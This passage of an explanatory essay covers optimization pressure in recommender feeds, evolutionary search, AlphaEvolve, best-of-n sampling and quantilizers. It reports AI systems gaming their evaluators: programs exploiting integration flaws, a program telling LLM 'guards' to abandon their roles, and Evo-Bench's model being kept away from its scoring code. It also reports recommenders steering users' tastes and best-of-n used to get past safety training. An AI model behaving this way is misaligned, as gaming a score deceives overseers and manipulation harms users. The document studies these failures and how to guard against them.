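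This is the same feedback loop as in the kettle example, except that it involves a person's temper instead of a page's position. An angry reply raises the predicted chance of another, so the feed shows more provocative posts, which draw more replies. The researchers did not control X's ranking, so they could observe the mismatch but not prove that replies caused it.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

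Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the ranking of feeds on X without the platform's help. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered their recommended feed before they saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. About a tenth of the posts that people saw before the changes began were hostile by this measure.

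After three days with the normal feed, the experiment ran for a week. In one trial, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feed, cutting exposure by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts and raised exposure by 23%. Everyone rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

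People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17, so either effect might be very small. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. People also reported about 5 points less anger while scrolling in the first trial and about 5 points more in the second, but these changes in mood did not appear in the survey after the experiment. Nearly three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

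The final version of Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), published in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, puts the shift at about two points. The study is the clearest evidence that the order of a feed alters how people feel about each other. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues discuss, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for up to three months and found no significant effect on polarization. The two results are compatible, because a chronological feed changes many things at once, including how much politics a person sees, whereas the extension moved only posts that a model had marked as hostile. Warmer feelings over one week may also fade with time.

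The reordering had no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes, reposts or replies. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts got more than non-political ones. A program that ranks by engagement may well promote hostile posts simply because they are political.

### Users who become easier to predict

A ranker could raise its score by changing its audience, as well as by picking posts that suit the audience it has. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) discusses a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Suppose a news site has 50 readers who always choose sport, whose clicks it predicts correctly 90% of the time, and 50 readers with mixed interests, whose clicks it predicts correctly 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 70%. If it drives the second group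 away by showing them only football, its accuracy rises to 90%, even though it has learned nothing new about any reader.

Krueger and colleagues call a change that a system causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. They distinguish between having an incentive to cause this shift, because it would raise the score, and learning to follow that incentive. Ordinary training usually leaves the incentive *hidden*, meaning that it exists but the system does not learn to follow it. For example, a program that adjusts itself after each click, using only that click, does not learn how showing football today affects next month's audience.

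To see when that protection fails, they built a small game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the learner's score in the current round by half a point but lowers its score in the next round by a full point. They set the learner to maximize only its current-round score, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. They then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. In large populations, the learners now often cooperated, although no single learner had begun to plan. Those that happened to cooperate ended up in better positions and scored higher, so the copying step kept them.

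When a company tests several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the most successful one, the test also rewards the effects each version had on its users during that month, even if each version was designed only to get the next click. Gwern's suspicion that Google Maps might be a "secret agent" rests on the same idea.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site where every article increased interest in its topic and bored readers tended to leave. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The audience typically ended up with only one type of reader. The researchers designed the simulated readers to be changeable, so the experiment does not show how changeable real readers are. It suggests, however, that a standard change to the training method can turn a harmless recommender into one that reshapes its audience, even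 when the criterion stays the same. One remedy, moving learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own influence, worked in a separate game but failed on the news site.

Engineers sometimes expose a recommender to this incentive on purpose. Many recommenders now use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a long period, so the effect of today's video on next month's tastes counts directly toward the score. Carroll and colleagues simulated this with users who slowly adopt tastes that the available content satisfies more easily. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, which makes them more rewarding to serve. The table gives total scores for a recommender that optimizes only for the next choice, one that plans ahead, and one that plans ahead with a penalty for changing users. The first column measures engagement as the users experience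 it. The others rate the same recommendations by the users' original tastes and by the tastes they would have developed if shown items at random.

| Recommender | Engagement | By original tastes | By tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planner got the most engagement by steering users into one region of taste, where what they watched was worthless by their original standards. The recommender that looked only at the next choice moved users in the same direction, but less. The penalty worked, but it reduced the planner's engagement by about 30%. Deciding which changes to penalize is hard because people's tastes also change for good reasons, and Carroll and colleagues describe their standards only as a cautious starting point. They also designed the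 simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, and say that this need not be true in real settings.

### The sleep reminders

Better evidence of a live loop comes from an experiment in which the platform was, at least publicly, trying to reduce use. In spring 2022 the Chinese video platform recruited 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. In the experiment, which Luo and colleagues analysed, the platform added a small bonus to the score of these clips between one and five in the morning for a random tenth of its users, and removed it once a user had received a clip. The bonus did not force a clip into anyone's feed. About 18% of the treated users in the sample received one during the week, compared with about 2% of the others.

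Treated users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the bonus ended. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the system had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. In their account, when these people responded to the reminders, which were meant to discourage late nights, the system updated its estimate of their tastes and showed them more celebrity entertainment, which kept them up.

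The random assignment makes the rise in use hard to dispute. The explanation rests on less direct evidence, such as changes in which categories of video people received, but it accounts for the persistence of the rise better than the novelty of the clips would. Luo and colleagues see the outcome partly as an improvement, since the feed had come to match people's tastes more closely. That may be right about the videos, but it is harder to accept about the hour, and the score had no term for sleep. The viewers had also changed the conditions on which the next recommendation depended, as drivers do when they crowd a road because an app recommended it.

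### Who does the steering

One could conclude that these systems steer people without any agent being involved. Nobody at X decided to show a Democrat in Ohio a particular insult, and the Chinese platform's own campaign had the opposite effect to its stated purpose. The program scored options, returned the best, and learned from the responses. Combined with human habits, that loop pushed people towards anger or late nights, which served the criterion in a way no one had selected.

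On the other reading, the companies are in charge. Luo and colleagues report that the platform's business goals determine the weights, and that its revenue from advertising, gifts and sales depends on people using the app. Someone decided that a reply should count for more than a like, and companies can change such decisions. After the 2026 study appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the platform had changed its ranking and that recommendations of rage-inducing posts had fallen by an order of magnitude. If one adjustment can remove nine tenths of this material, its earlier abundance resulted from policy, or at least neglect. Piccardi and colleagues' result also supports this reading, because a feed with far fewer hostile posts did not measurably reduce engagement, though a platform with hundreds of millions of users might notice a loss too small for a study of 1,256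 people to detect.

The second reading better explains responsibility, and the first better explains how the harm arises. A company that gives replies a high weight has chosen to promote replies, not anger. The program promotes anger because anger produces replies, and nobody may know this until someone measures the result. During that interval, a ranked feed carries agent-like risk. Once the company has the measurements and keeps the weights, it has chosen the push towards anger, and the ranker is carrying out a policy, much as the route planner did when Google penalized congested roads.

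How long the interval lasts depends on who can observe the effect. A user sees one feed and cannot compare it with the one a different criterion would have produced. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to study X without the platform's cooperation, but they could only reorder posts X had already selected and could not retrain the underlying system. The platform can run the full comparison, though a short test may miss the effect. Luo and colleagues needed a control group and two months of records to find that the reminders were keeping people awake.

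## Evolutionary search for designs and programs

In a ranked feed, it is hard to separate the effect of selection from that of human habits. Evolutionary search runs without those habits. A program generates variants of a design, scores them, keeps the best and generates new variants from those. In the classic form, the changes are random and nothing in the process plans or wants anything, so the results show what selection can do alone.

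### Why repetition matters

Suppose a design consists of twenty switches, and its score is the number that are on. A program starts with ten on, flips one at random, and keeps the change only if the score rises. With k switches still off, the next improvement takes 20/k tries on average. Turning them all on takes an average of 20 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 59 tries. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings scores that high, so the result is 20 bits of selection. Picking the best of 59 random settings would give about 6 bits.

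The loop is efficient because the score rewards partial progress. If only the complete setting earned a point, every incomplete setting would score the same, and the program could not build on the better ones. Engineers therefore have to write criteria that reward designs before they work, and these criteria may also reward designs that can't be developed into working ones.

### Thompson's tone detector

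Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) described the first circuit evolved directly on a reconfigurable chip. Software sets what each of the chip's small logic cells does and which neighbours it connects to. Thompson used a block of 100 cells configured by 1,800 bits, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible configurations.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. Thompson gave it no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, whereas the two tones repeat every 1,000,000 and 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

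Each candidate received five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order, while an instrument added up its output voltage over each burst. The criterion was

score = 1/10 × |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|,

which grows with the difference between the circuit's responses to the two tones. When Thompson set both constants to 1, the search got stuck on useless circuits that simply passed the input through to the output, because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. He then chose constants that gave those circuits a score of zero. An earlier criterion, which recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed because it didn't reward small improvements.

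The search started with 50 random strings of bits. In each generation it copied the best string unchanged and bred 49 others, mostly from high-ranking parents, changing about 2.7 bits in each on average. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no connected path to the output. When Thompson froze one of these unconnected cells, the circuit worked much worse. He suspected they influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

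The chip's makers intended each cell to be a logic gate that outputs either 0 or 1. In a simulation of logic gates, each string would describe only a logic circuit. On the real chip, the same string configures a physical object whose voltages vary continuously and whose parts disturb one another. The same set of strings can therefore produce more kinds of behavior on the chip than in the simulation, and the test favored any behavior that separated the tones. Thompson wanted this because he had set out to learn what silicon could do without the rules that engineers follow to keep circuits understandable.

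The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over the range of about 10°C to which the population had been exposed, but its output flickered at 23.5°C and 43.0°C. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the previously best circuit scored about 7% lower, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. He planned to test future candidates on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, so that a circuit relying on the quirks of one chip would score badly.

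### The oscillator that picked up radio signals

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a stranger result in 2002. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, here at 25 kHz. The search could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, but it had no capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's rhythm. Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so Layzell had to reward any output signal, even noise, to get the search started. The score was

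a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency in hertz, and f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of twenty readings taken over two milliseconds. The ratio rewards a steady frequency. Below 60 Hz a circuit scored only a, which stopped the 50 Hz hum of the mains from counting as oscillation.

Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were stable enough over two milliseconds to score well. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch supplied the very high resistance that a receiver needs.

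Bird and Layzell's search was nominally over ways of connecting ten transistors, but each candidate circuit also included the board's tracks, its switches and any source of radiation in the room. Other circuits stopped working when somebody unplugged the oscilloscope, which had been giving them a path to ground, or disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer has to specify in advance which outside influences can reach the circuit. They had anticipated interference from the mains but not from the computers.

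### AlphaEvolve

In the current version of the loop, a language model replaces the random changes. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves computer programs. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns a score. AlphaEvolve shows a language model some of the better programs so far, asks it for improved versions, scores them and uses the best as material for the next round. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* reports that AlphaEvolve's program database takes in only high-ranking correct programs and balances their scores against diversity in features such as length. One program that AlphaEvolve wrote schedules work in Google's data centres and recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average.

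Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, most of which involved finding an object with some extreme property. They usually evolved programs that searched for such an object rather than programs that wrote one down directly. Each program had a fixed time limit of, say, 100 seconds and was scored by the best object it found. One slow call to the language model could then produce a program that ran millions of fast trials. In Demski's terms, AlphaEvolve was selecting among selection processes.

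Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known results for 23 of the problems and matched them for 36. For example, it raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have matched any one result in a few months, while the team needed a day or two.

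Unlike random mutations, these changes can make use of hints. In one problem, AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known construction, but it quickly got close once the team told it that a construction of that size was possible.

### Programs that beat the evaluator

Candidates also scored well by exploiting flaws in the evaluator, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". In the first problem they tried, the score depended on areas under curves, and AlphaEvolve's candidates were highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores by exploiting the team's method of integration. A computer usually estimates an area from the curve's height at a limited number of points. For example, if it averages the heights at ten points between 0 and 1, a curve that is zero except for ten spikes on those points, each 1 high and 0.001 wide, has an estimated area of 1 but a true area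 of 0.01. The team did not repair the experiment, but wrote that they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed size, which had worked on related problems.

Another problem is to find a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. In a blog post about the project, *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao (2025) recalls that the first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve quickly put many of the points in almost the same place. The published criterion divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so halving that side quadruples the penalty. With this criterion, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three others at the same distance from it, but none in which every vertex had four.

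The team built a similar safeguard into the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that fits round a corner in a corridor. A program describes the sofa's path as a series of positions, so the sofa might pass through a wall between two of them. The evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the known optimum. In a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the best earlier candidate.

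A program can also score well without fully doing what was asked. In a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team prompted AlphaEvolve to find a method for grids of every size but selected programs only by their scores on sizes that are perfect squares. The resulting program was optimal for perfect squares and unreliable for other sizes.

The oddest cases came from two experiments in which the evaluator contained cheap language models. In the first, a program had to identify a hidden function by questioning a model that had access to it and was supposed to answer only simple questions. The best programs phrased a question so that the model revealed the function. The team then restricted the model to yes-or-no answers, which seemed to help, although many of the answers were wrong.

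The second experiment was a logic puzzle in which cheap models played three guards, and a program had to find a $110 prize by asking them two questions. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should always win, but it averaged only $83 because complicated questions confused the guards. It tried simpler wording, and later candidates told the guards to abandon their roles. One of these won the full $110 every time. The language model that wrote the candidates had proposed attacking the simulation instead of solving the puzzle.

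### Systems from 2026

Later projects have met the same problem. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system like AlphaEvolve, to write rules for what a language model should discard from its working memory. The evaluator did not check whether programs stayed within the memory budget, and the search found a program that exploited this. The researchers added the check, corrected the programs and reran the test. In a longer run, the program from round 1,264 exploited a similar gap, so they discarded it and reported the one from round 1,073.

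An undetected exploit does more damage in an evolutionary loop than in a single round of selection, because the exploiting program becomes a parent. If its descendants double in number every round, they fill a population of 64 in six rounds. To prevent this, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) presents Vesper, a system in which a second AI agent reads the code of every candidate that passes the evaluator and bars those it judges to be exploits from becoming parents. The second agent's judgement then becomes part of the criterion, which is a weakness because a search can exploit a language model too, as with the guards in the logic puzzle.

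The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats the reported results of Google's AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks. But repeated rounds of selection may matter less here than they did for Thompson. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that asking a language model for many independent answers often does as well as evolving them, while generating a fraction of the text.

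### Whether exploiting a test is agent-like

On one view, these cases show that danger does not require an agent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers, and concludes that "optimization pressure does not respect the nominal boundaries of a task". The search that produced the radio had no model of the laboratory and no concept of a computer, yet it found a circuit that used a resource nobody had meant to provide and passed the test without doing the job. The paper expects ordinary constraints to become less reliable as optimizers become more capable, and Bostrom used the evolved circuits in a similar argument about planners.

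The opposite view is that the search only selects by its test, so fixing the test fixes the fault. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) described the radio circuit as having "cheated", but cheating implies knowing the rules. The circuit did not make the computers transmit anything, and it did not hide from the oscilloscope. A longer measurement or a shielded room would probably have ruled it out, just as the new criterion ruled out the crowded polygons.

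The second view is right about the radio, which posed no agent-like risk because it only received signals that were already in the air. The radio is an example of Goodhart's law applied to a larger set of options than the designers realized.

Fixing the test is difficult, though, because somebody first has to notice the fault. Impossible scores revealed it in the area problem, whereas the radio's score was merely good. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes work in complexity theory, where a computer can often confirm that a result is correct. By contrast, nobody can list everything in a laboratory that might affect a circuit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints they had to spell out. Bird and Layzell point out that strict constraints would make circuits easier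 to understand but would give up the advantages of unconventional designs, such as Thompson's detector with its 32 cells.

Whether a search can affect anything besides the candidate being tested also depends on how engineers build it. Thompson reset the chip before each trial so that no candidate could affect the next one's score. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), a language model improves the software that surrounds another AI agent. The model can read the expected answers, run commands and search the web. The researchers had to keep the scoring code out of its reach, so that it could not change the test instead of the software, and guard against it looking up the answers online.

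The logic puzzle comes closest to agent-like risk. Its score depended on how the guards responded, and the winning program got the right response with a message that overrode their instructions. If used on people, such a message would be manipulation that nobody had asked for, like the false seat warning on the booking site. A language model generated the message, and the loop kept it because it raised the score. Random changes to a program would almost never have produced it, so selection alone does not explain the result.

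## Choosing the best of many language-model answers

AlphaEvolve gets much of its strength from repeated rounds, while *best-of-n sampling* stops after one. A program puts the same question to a language model n times, scores the n answers with a second model and returns the highest-scoring one. This is Karnofsky's 2012 program, except that a language model generates the options at random instead of the programmer listing them, and the criterion rates the answers themselves instead of the predicted outcomes of actions.

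The scorer is usually a *reward model*, a neural network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Sampling many answers helps because a model that usually fails may sometimes succeed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that if a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, 50 attempts have a 99.5% chance of including at least one correct answer. The same calculation applies to rare harmful answers, so it can also be used to work out how dangerous the selection can be.

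### Why n draws multiply a rare harm by at most n

Suppose each draw has probability p of giving a harmful answer. The program can return a harmful answer only if at least one of its n draws is harmful, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most n × p, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their chances. If p is one in a million and n is 100, the chosen answer is harmful with probability at most one in ten thousand.

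This holds for any scorer, even one that is broken or was trained by an enemy. The worst possible scorer rates every harmful answer above every harmless one, so the program returns a harmful answer whenever it has drawn one. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) constructs such a case and shows that the scorer's average error can still be tiny, because it is wrong only about the rare harmful answer. If p is one in a million, a program that draws a million answers would return the harmful one about 63% of the time. Good average accuracy therefore doesn't prevent harmful outputs once n gets close to 1/p.

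Choosing the best of n answers can make any particular answer at most n times as likely as it was. Let F be the probability that one draw scores no higher than some answer y, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, the original probability of y is F − G. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability that the best of n draws is y as Fⁿ − Gⁿ. Because F and G lie between 0 and 1, that difference is at most n × (F − G). For best-of-16, the largest possible increase is therefore a factor of 16, or 4 bits, since 16 is 2⁴.

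### The average shift

Most answers the program returns have become more likely by less than a factor of n. The usual measure of the average increase is the *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the program returns.

Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, high values are more common, and the density at u is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio is then ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The average of ln u for the best of n draws is −1/n, so the average shift is

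ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this comes to 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 2.65 bits. The 4-bit maximum applies only at the top, where u = 1.

Researchers had often treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper limit. Suppose a model answers yes or no with equal probability, and the scorer rates yes higher. Best-of-16 almost always answers yes, a shift of just under 1 bit, while the formula gives 2.65 bits. The shift can't exceed 1 bit for any n, because the probability of yes can at most double. The formula is accurate when every possible answer is so unlikely that n draws rarely include the same one twice, as with long texts.

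A small shift also limits the benefit. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a program that shifts the model by K nats cannot raise average quality by more than √(2K). For the best of 16 answers, that limit is 1.92, and a perfect scorer would achieve about 1.77.

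### When a larger n gives worse answers

The bound on rare harms does not cover ordinary quality. With a perfect scorer, a larger n could never make the average chosen answer worse, so any decline must come from errors in the scorer. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that no other scorer would do better than a perfect one in best-of-n.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n, using a small model to pick the winners and the large one to score them.

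As n grew, the small model's scores kept rising, while true quality rose, peaked and fell. The curve for true quality fits

R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n),

and α and β depend on the scorer. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for illustration, the curve looks like this:

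| n | d | True quality gained |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, because with such errors true quality keeps rising, as it did when the program chose among 1,024 options instead of 8. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for example, a scorer may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Larger scorers and more training pairs reduced the problem, though with fewer than about 2,000 pairs the scorers were barely better than chance. Human raters sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, but the set-up leaves out this source of error because it counts the large model's labels as correct by definition.

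Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stand-in of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the peak gain grows in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4. Their theory suggests that engineers should increase n roughly in proportion to M, since a smaller n wastes data and a larger one risks a decline.

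Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the decline in true quality to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. They proved that under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. A company therefore has at most one turning point to look for, but finding it requires true scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a slower and better judge. They also tested a softer rule that picks among the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. When the scorer was wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 answers, this rule, properly tuned, beat plain best-of-n by about 10% from roughly n = 50.

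Some declines are much steeper. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave a small language model three sets of reasoning problems and drew up to 512 answers per problem. They also tried penalizing unusual answers, which they identified by training a second network to predict the scorer's internal response to typical answers. They took a large prediction error as a sign that the scorer could not be trusted on that answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

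| Selection by | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH-500) | Hard reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Scorer minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On the hard reasoning problems, choosing the highest-scored of 512 answers got almost none right, while choosing the most typical answer, regardless of score, got 22.1% right. The penalty helped on all three sets, although Yu and colleagues had trained it only on the school maths. These results come from one small model and mostly one scorer, so the exact figures will not carry over to other systems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that scorer errors usually begin to dominate somewhere between 64 and 256 answers.

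### Errors with heavy tails

The possible harm from over-selection depends on how often the scorer makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the sum of true quality and an error. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay. Normal distributions have light tails.

Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, a heavy tail. Among a thousand answers, the best quality is about 3.2 and the largest error is typically around 10. Among a million, the best quality is about 4.9 and the largest error is around 100. The top score is then almost entirely error, and the answer that receives it has ordinary quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that in such cases, as the required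 score rises, the average quality of the answers that reach it falls back to the average for random answers. If the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently light tails, average quality instead rises without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. This seems to conflict with the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, and Kwa and colleagues suspect the explanation is that error and quality are not independent.

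One of their examples shows that error which depends on quality can do damage even without heavy tails. Quality is again normal with standard deviation 1. The scorer is exact except on mediocre answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with standard deviation 2. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality. Yet only about one draw in a billion has a true quality of 6 or more, while about one in 800 is a mediocre answer that scores 6 or more because of error. A program that picks the highest-scoring of enough answers will almost always return a mediocre one.

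Wachi and colleagues studied the same effect in a system with a safety filter. The filter removes answers it judges unsafe, and the program returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. In a simulation, 1% of draws were unsafe answers that passed the filter, 39% were safe answers that passed, and the filter removed the rest. The scorer's errors were five times as spread out for the unsafe answers as for the safe ones. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws.

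Their test on a real model gave a milder result. They drew 256 answers to each of 714 prompts asking for harmful content and used a separate classifier to decide which answers were unsafe. With a scorer called Beaver, the share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. In most of the unsafe cases at n = 256, an unsafe answer outscored an available safe one. With another scorer, Skywork, and everything else unchanged, the share fell to 6.8%. Selection can thus make a system safer or less safe, depending on how the scorer ranks the few unsafe answers the model produces. The n × p bound is useless here because 256 times 9.1% is far more than 100%.

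### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 workshop paper as a way to limit over-selection. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely they are to take each one. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, using the original weights. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%.

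Sampling only from the top fraction q of the base distribution makes each action in that fraction 1/q times as likely as before and rules out the others. So if no action has negative harm, the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it was before. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or how harmful they are.

Suppose a company's model writes replies to customers, and one reply in a million leads to a lawsuit costing a million euros. The expected cost is 1 euro per reply. If a 0.01-quantilizer chooses the replies, picking at random from the top-scoring 1%, the expected cost is at most 100 euros, which it reaches only if every ruinous reply is in that 1%. If ruinous replies are as common there as elsewhere, the cost stays at 1 euro. A program that searched all possible replies for the highest score might choose a ruinous one every time.

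Best-of-100 can also raise an answer's probability at most 100-fold, but it gets a lower expected score than a quantilizer with the same limit. With normally distributed scores and a 16-fold limit, for example, a quantilizer's average score is about 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16. Taylor proved that for a given limit on how far any action's probability may rise, no rule gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer, a result Ryan Carey discusses in *When to use quantilization* (2019).

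GreaterWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than something one could build. This is too pessimistic for language models, since the model itself can supply the base distribution. A program could draw 1,600 answers and pick one of the best 100 at random. Each draw has at most a one-in-100 chance of selection, so no answer becomes more than 1,600/100 = 16 times as likely as in a single draw from the model. Drawing 16,000 and picking from the best 1,000 gives the same limit.

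The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it offers little protection if that distribution is bad. MIRI gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by giving people some other fatal illness. A quantilizer will probably avoid this plan if people would hardly ever choose it, but it may well choose the plan if the base distribution gives it a substantial probability.

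The guarantee also gets weaker as the task gets harder. If one answer in a thousand solves the problem, q has to be about 0.001 for the program to find one reliably, and harmful answers may become up to a thousand times as likely. If one answer in a billion solves it, they may become up to a billion times as likely, so the guarantee gives no protection against a harm that started with a one-in-a-million chance. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that the base model already sometimes does well.

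Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of choices 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the original distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to decisions with many steps and gives a reasonably fast algorithm, so computation isn't the main difficulty.

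### What the bounds take for granted

Both guarantees depend on the original model's p being small for the specific question asked. A model that gives harmful answers to one ordinary question in a million may give them one time in a hundred to a cleverly worded request. Beirami and colleagues note that attackers also use best-of-n, drawing answers until one gets past the model's safety training. The attacker then does the selecting and can easily make n large.

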